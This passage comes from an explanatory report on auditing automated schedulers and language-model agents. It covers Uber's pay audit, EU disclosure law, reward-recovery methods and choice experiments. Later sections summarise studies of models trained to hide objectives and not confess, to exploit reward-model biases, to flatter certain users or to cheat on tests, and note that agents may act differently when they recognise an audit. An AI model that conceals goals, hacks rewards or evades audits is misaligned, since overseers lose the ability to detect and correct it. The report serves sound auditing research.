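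This happens in realistic simulations too. In *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II* (2026), an approximate method did slightly worse than the best choice in each cycle but better over time, because it kept more options open. Minimizing the suboptimality loss cycle by cycle would count the choices behind that advantage as errors. *GenMatch* also tests dispatchers that learn to estimate each assignment's longer-term value. To audit such a system, the auditor has to either include a candidate term for future value or model the whole sequence with a reward function.

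The auditor should also analyse each plan as the scheduler made it, using the information the scheduler had at the time. The schedule an organization carries out may combine the first day of many different plans. If forecasts changed every night, that combined schedule may not fit any single objective, even if the scheduler optimized the same one every time.

An auditor can also mistake the effects of inputs they can't see for preferences. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* describes SchedMate, which uses language models to read source code and logs and estimate how long computing jobs will take. If such a system consistently overestimated the length of one department's jobs, a scheduler with equal weights might keep postponing them because they seemed to offer little for the machine time they needed. An auditor who used the actual durations would infer that the scheduler disfavours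 the department. The department would be right to complain, but the remedy would be to improve the estimates, not change the weights. The auditor can distinguish biased estimates from unequal weights only if the log contains the estimates.

### The audit of Uber

Binns and colleagues worked with Uber drivers and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain their data. In the UK and the EU, data protection law lets people request the personal data a company holds about them. The researchers combined the responses for 258 UK drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Each response typically contained 40 to 45 files. Payments had no trip number, so the researchers matched them to trips by time.

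The audit compared drivers' work before and after the new pricing system. Average pay per hour, including time spent waiting for a job, fell from £22.20 to £19.06, adjusted for inflation. Of the 114 drivers with data for the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour. Uber rejected the findings, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study that finds drivers see drop* (2025). Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of the pricing system, because passenger demand and the number of drivers also changed. Their volunteers may also have had more problems with Uber than other drivers.

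An auditor should test a stated policy on individual decisions as well as on averages. Uber, for example, said that its share of fares had stayed at about 25%, and the average in the data was 25%. But the median was 29%, and on some trips Uber kept more than half. Its share also tended to rise with the fare, so Uber's income per hour of driving, after paying the driver, was 38% higher than before.

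An auditor can't estimate the dispatcher's objective from the data. The data show which trips each volunteer received, but not which other drivers were nearby when Uber assigned them. The UK has about 100,000 Uber drivers, so the data omit nearly all the competing drivers, and the auditor can't reconstruct the feasible set. The data also can't confirm or rule out the suspicion that Uber sends fewer offers to drivers who reject them. Drivers whose pay held up after the change tended to accept slightly more offers. The dispatcher might have rewarded them for accepting, or they might have earned more because they spent less time waiting.

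### What the law lets outsiders see

Recent EU laws give some outsiders more access, though less than a full audit needs. The Platform Work Directive requires companies such as delivery apps to tell workers and their representatives the main parameters their automated systems use and how important each one is, which gives an auditor a stated objective to test. Workers can have their data sent to a third party, their representatives can consult an expert, and courts can order companies to disclose confidential evidence. However, only four countries met the deadline of 2 December 2026 for putting the directive into national law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*). The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include those used in employment (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *AI Act*), won't apply until 2 December 2027 because the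 EU amended the Act in July 2026. Even then, they will cover a private company's existing scheduler only if its design changes significantly. The amended Act lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights request documents through the authorities that supervise AI systems. It also lets the EU's AI Office appoint outside auditors and order access to the systems that office oversees. None of these provisions gives an independent researcher a general right to see the options a scheduler rejected or to submit test instances.

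## Can these methods audit agents that plan open-ended tasks?

An auditor can describe a scheduler's options with a few constraints. But suppose a user asks a language model agent to arrange a trip to a conference. The agent could search for flights, suggest a train, ask a question or email the organizers, and nobody can list everything else it could do. If it books a flight, an auditor can't calculate the suboptimality loss, because that requires knowing the best alternative.

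Researchers have found two partial substitutes for the missing feasible set. They can sample alternatives from an earlier version of the same model and look for a reward that explains how the current model's choices differ. They can also have the agent choose from a short menu they wrote, so the feasible set is known. So far, studies of these methods have covered only single short decisions, such as finishing a sentence or picking a product, not plans with many steps.

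### Comparing a model with its earlier version

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning, using a *reward model* that scores its responses. They usually add a penalty for moving away from the earlier version. If this training reaches the optimum, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(r/κ), where r is the reward and κ is the strength of the penalty. This is Boltzmann choice weighted by the earlier version's probabilities.

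An auditor can rearrange the formula to recover the reward. For two responses a and b to the same prompt,

r(a) − r(b) = κ[ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) − ln(π(b)/π₀(b))],

where π₀ and π are the probabilities before and after the adjustment. Suppose the earlier version refused a certain request 10% of the time and gave a short answer 30% of the time, and the adjusted version does each 30% of the time. Refusals became three times as common, while short answers didn't change. The reward for refusing must therefore be higher by κ ln 3, or about 1.1κ, even though the two responses are now equally common.

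The method thus recovers what the adjustment rewarded but misses any habit the model already had, because that habit cancels out. The auditor also needs the earlier version of the model, which the developer may not release.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) used this kind of comparison on small public models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier to supply the reward, and then tried to recover that reward. The original and trained versions continued the same prompts by about 20 tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers assumed that the trained version's text tends to earn more reward, and that the reward is a weighted sum of numerical text features. They then used Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to estimate a probability distribution over the weights.

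The recovered reward picked out the trained version's text in 75% of pairs for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and in 77% for one with 8 billion. Guessing would give 50%. Perfect accuracy was probably impossible, because at most about a quarter of the untrained models' continuations were toxic even on high-risk prompts. In a second test, where the planted reward was for helpfulness, accuracy was about 73% for both models.

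Bou and colleagues also used the recovered toxicity reward to retrain the earlier version of the model. They had processed the data in five rounds, updating the distribution each time. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text, and its toxicity fell about as much as under the original reward. This test is more demanding than the pairwise one, because a reward can rank most existing texts correctly and still give a high score to nonsense.

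The distribution over weights became narrower with each round, which the researchers interpret as evidence that the data were identifying the reward. But their approximation treats the uncertainties about the weights as independent. Suppose two features always rise and fall together, so the data can reveal only the sum of their weights. If the two weights start with equal and independent uncertainty, the exact variance of each cannot fall below half its starting value. The approximation calculates each weight's variance as if the other weight were known, so both variances shrink towards zero as data accumulate. A narrow distribution is therefore weak evidence that the data have identified the reward. In one comparison, five rounds instead of one made the distribution much narrower but left the pairwise accuracy almost unchanged, at 75% compared with 76%.

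*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. For each prompt, the network scores one response from the trained version of a model and four from the earlier version, and learns to score the trained version's highest. The researchers tested this on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, trained in turn with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and known rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89, where 1 means both rank responses identically. They then trained new models on the recovered rewards. GPT-4, acting as a judge, preferred the new models' responses to the originals' in 46% to 49% of comparisons, so it rated the two about equally.

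The researchers next look for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing its task better. They divide the recovered reward into contributions from separate features using a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that splits another network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then take about 100 to 500 responses that they already know are hacked, and flag any feature whose contribution to the reward on these responses is positive and at least two standard deviations higher than usual.

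For a model whose reward favoured long answers, this method flagged 22 features, which fell into four groups: extra elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. The flagged features scored a hacked response higher than an ordinary one 88% of the time, compared with 79% for a simple measure of length. These features belong to the auditor's reward network, so they can help explain the language model's behaviour but can't show what the language model itself represents.

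### Planted objectives and suspected ones

| Test | What the researchers planted | What they already knew when they looked for it |
|---|---|---|
| Bou and colleagues | A reward for avoiding toxicity or for being helpful | Which property to check |
| Beigi and colleagues, recovering rewards | Five known reward models | Which reward to compare with the recovered one |
| Beigi and colleagues, finding hacking | Rewards that models could exploit, for example with long answers | Labelled examples of hacking |

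Both studies recovered planted rewards well enough to reproduce the behaviour those rewards had caused, but neither tested whether the method could find an objective that the study's designers did not suspect. Bou and colleagues used prompts from a dataset made for studying toxic text, then checked whether the recovered reward separated toxic text from the rest. The reward's weights apply to unnamed numerical features, so an auditor who hadn't thought of toxicity would have had to read many high-scoring and low-scoring texts and guess what distinguished them.

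Beigi and colleagues' method can reveal unexpected details, such as a model's use of caveats to lengthen its answers, but only for kinds of hacking that the auditor already has examples of. The researchers acknowledge that this limits its use for "unanticipated hacking behaviors".

### Offering the agent a menu

In a choice experiment, the researcher controls the options and records the decisions. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* and asked three language models to buy a product for a typical person. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four. They created 500 pages for each of eight product categories, randomly changing the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and promotional tags.

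They then estimated a weight for each of these attributes, assuming Boltzmann choice. The ratio of two weights gives the exchange rate between those attributes. For GPT-4.1, an extra 0.1 stars added 0.83 to a product's score, while the weight on the logarithm of price was −1.612. A price rise of about 67% would therefore cancel out the better rating, since exp(0.83/1.612) ≈ 1.67. The table shows the price rise that would cancel out each improvement.

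| Improvement | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving from the bottom row to the top | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| Gaining an "Overall Pick" tag | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Gaining 0.1 stars | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Doubling the number of reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

The menu is a feasible set that the auditor can change, so changing it is the closest equivalent to varying a scheduler's constraints. The random prices and ratings change how much more the agent must pay for a better product, just as the changing exchange rate altered the trade-off between the two departments' computing hours.

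Random variation also separates attributes that normally go together. Real shops may put their most popular products in the top row, so an auditor couldn't tell from a log of purchases whether an agent favours popular products or high positions. Here the position was random, and all three models favoured the top row. An operator would be unlikely to include position in a stated objective, and an auditor who varied only prices and ratings would have missed this preference.

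The experiment can't estimate weights for attributes that stayed fixed, such as each product's brand. It also isolates one step of shopping, while a real agent decides which sites to search, which products to open and when to stop looking. An auditor could save an agent's state partway through such a task, change one option and run the agent again from that point. This would measure its trade-offs at that step, but not how it chose the earlier steps.

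*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to honesty and kindness. In one scenario, a person who baked a cake asks the speaker how it tasted. The language model is told the speaker's true rating out of five stars, then picks one of eight phrases, such as "not amazing". The researchers estimated the weights on three goals: conveying the truth, making the listener feel good, and appearing to strike a certain balance between the two.

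In this experiment, the available phrases stay the same, but the number of stars the cake deserves changes how much honesty and kindness conflict. At five stars, praise is both honest and kind, so the speaker's choice reveals little about the weights on the two goals. At one star, the speaker has to give up some honesty or some kindness.

Murthy and colleagues checked the method by instructing models to pursue particular goals. When they told a model to be informative, its estimated weight on truth was high, as it should have been. When they told it to make someone feel good, the weight on truth fell, but the weight that increased most was the one on appearances, not the one on the listener's feelings. The researchers suggest this pattern is a sign of sycophancy. They propose testing the idea on models trained to be sycophantic, but did not do so. They also took the three goals from a model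 of human politeness, and say other goals might describe language models better.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, planted a preference and then looked for it. They first asked 12 language models to choose between investments and summarized each model's choices with the formula

value = μ − b(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is its standard deviation and b measures dislike of risk. Suppose one investment has a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has 12% and 35%. A model with b below about 0.0056 would take the riskier one. The estimates ranged from 0.003 to 0.011, so different models would make different choices for the same client.

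The researchers then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 towards two chosen values of b, 0.0001 and 0.0045. They report that its choices matched both targets with high precision. Of the studies described here, this is the clearest case of a choice experiment detecting a planted weight. However, the researchers fitted the same formula they had planted, so the result doesn't show what would happen if an auditor used the wrong one.

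### Searching without a list of goals

Marks and co-authors set auditors a harder problem in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Other teams, who did not know this, had to find the objective. They tested the model's behaviour, examined its internal activity and analysed its training data, among other techniques. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to these samples failed.

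The inverse methods had much less to discover, because their designers already knew which reward or goals to look for. Most of the methods also used only behaviour, so they had less information than the three successful teams. One team's failure suggests that an auditor who has only behaviour to work from may struggle, though it can't prove that behaviour is insufficient.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the versions not to confess. An investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 talked to each version and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs.

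The success rate rose to 58.0% with a tool that gave the target many varied passages to continue. Tools that examined the target's internal activity helped in some cases, but none did as well overall as the best behavioural tools. Success also depended on how the researchers trained the target. The average success rate across tools was only 22.2% for the hardest group of models.

The investigating agent often had relevant evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. An internal tool detected features related to the formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

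Inverse methods also have difficulty with goals missing from the list of candidate terms. An auditor could therefore use an open-ended search to find the terms, then run a choice experiment to measure how much each one matters. The AuditBench models are public, so researchers could use them to test whether inverse methods can find behaviours that someone else planted. None of the inverse studies described here did this.

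### Preferences that change with the context

A language model may have no stable objective for these methods to find. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on numerical estimates of a person's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much the person would pay for an item. The answers were so inconsistent that no single utility function (a formula that scores every option) could summarize them faithfully. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared the principles that models claimed to follow with those that their choices revealed, and found that even minor changes of context could substantially alter the preferences they expressed.

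Other experiments found much more consistent choices. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as two policies or saving the lives of people from two countries. A utility function fitted to some of a model's choices correctly predicted 94% of the others on average.

The results may differ because models are more consistent about which option is better than about how much better it is. In their investment experiment, Buchanan and Foster found that models rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But adding a third option that was clearly worse often changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. An auditor should therefore trust a clear ranking more than the exact size of a weight.

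An agent could also follow a fixed order of priorities instead of weighing goals against one another. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports that price affected shopping agents' choices much more when the products had equal ratings. The paper suggests that the agents compare ratings first and use price to break ties.

Fixed weights could produce the same pattern, though. Suppose one product's better rating adds 3 to its score and a higher price subtracts 1. Under Boltzmann choice with β = 1, the higher price lowers the chance that the agent chooses it over one rival from 95% to 88%. With equal ratings, the same price difference would lower that chance from 50% to 27%. To distinguish the two explanations, an auditor can keep increasing the price of the better-rated product. An agent with fixed weights will eventually switch to the cheaper product, while an agent with a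 strict order of priorities will keep choosing the better-rated one.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* concludes that researchers should use such experiments as diagnostics of a trained system, not as evidence that it has a stable utility function. But the system may not need a stable utility function to be audited. For example, if an operator claims that its shopping agent ignores advertising, the auditor needs to know how the agent behaves under the operator's instructions and on the pages it actually sees. The auditor can estimate weights separately for different instructions and tasks, then report how much the weights vary.

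The results also need a date and a model version. Allouah and colleagues found that an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its preference from the bottom row to the top. Telling models to ignore position did little to reduce the effect, so an operator's instructions are not reliable evidence of how its agent chooses.

### Choices that don't predict effort

A model may not work towards an objective, even a consistent one. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with the rankings they had estimated. They asked each model to write a competition entry, such as an essay, a grant abstract or a translation. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models then compared an entry written for a high-ranked outcome with one written for a low-ranked outcome and judged which was better, without knowing which was which.

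If the rankings worked as incentives, the models should have written better for the outcomes they preferred. Work for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of untied comparisons, which is no better than chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect. Work written after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% of the time, with a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models were capable of doing better.

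The fitted utilities predicted further choices between outcomes but not how well the models worked to bring those outcomes about. This supports the distinction between a behavioural objective and one represented inside the planner. The models may still have goals, since the experiment tested only one way in which a preference might affect behaviour. For instance, they wrote worse when winning would fund something plainly harmful.

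An auditor who only wants to predict more decisions of the kind already observed may not need to know what the model represents. If a shopping agent consistently favours the top row, customers will pay more for products there whether or not the agent has anything like a goal. Whether it has one matters more for predicting behaviour in a different kind of task. The auditor should then test that task directly or look for other evidence, such as training data or the model's internal activity.

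### Triggers that never appear in the data

An agent may behave normally except in rare circumstances. Suppose a travel agent's software favours one airline, but only on a type of trip that makes up one in 10,000 requests. A random log of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of containing no such trip. With 30,000 requests, the chance is still about 5%. A Bayesian method would give no warning, because its uncertainty would keep shrinking as ordinary trips accumulated.

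The auditor can look for triggers instead of waiting for them. One hidden behaviour in AuditBench was to give only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. The investigating agent rarely discovered this through ordinary conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues then gave it a tool that made the target write messages as if it were the user. The target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to test how the target treated people from different companies. The agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs for one version of the target and 14 of 16 for another.

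An auditor who suspects that a user's employer affects the agent's behavior can vary the employer at random and estimate its effect. But this only works for triggers that the auditor has thought of or that a search has uncovered. The audit itself can also be a trigger, since an agent that can recognize a test may behave differently during one.
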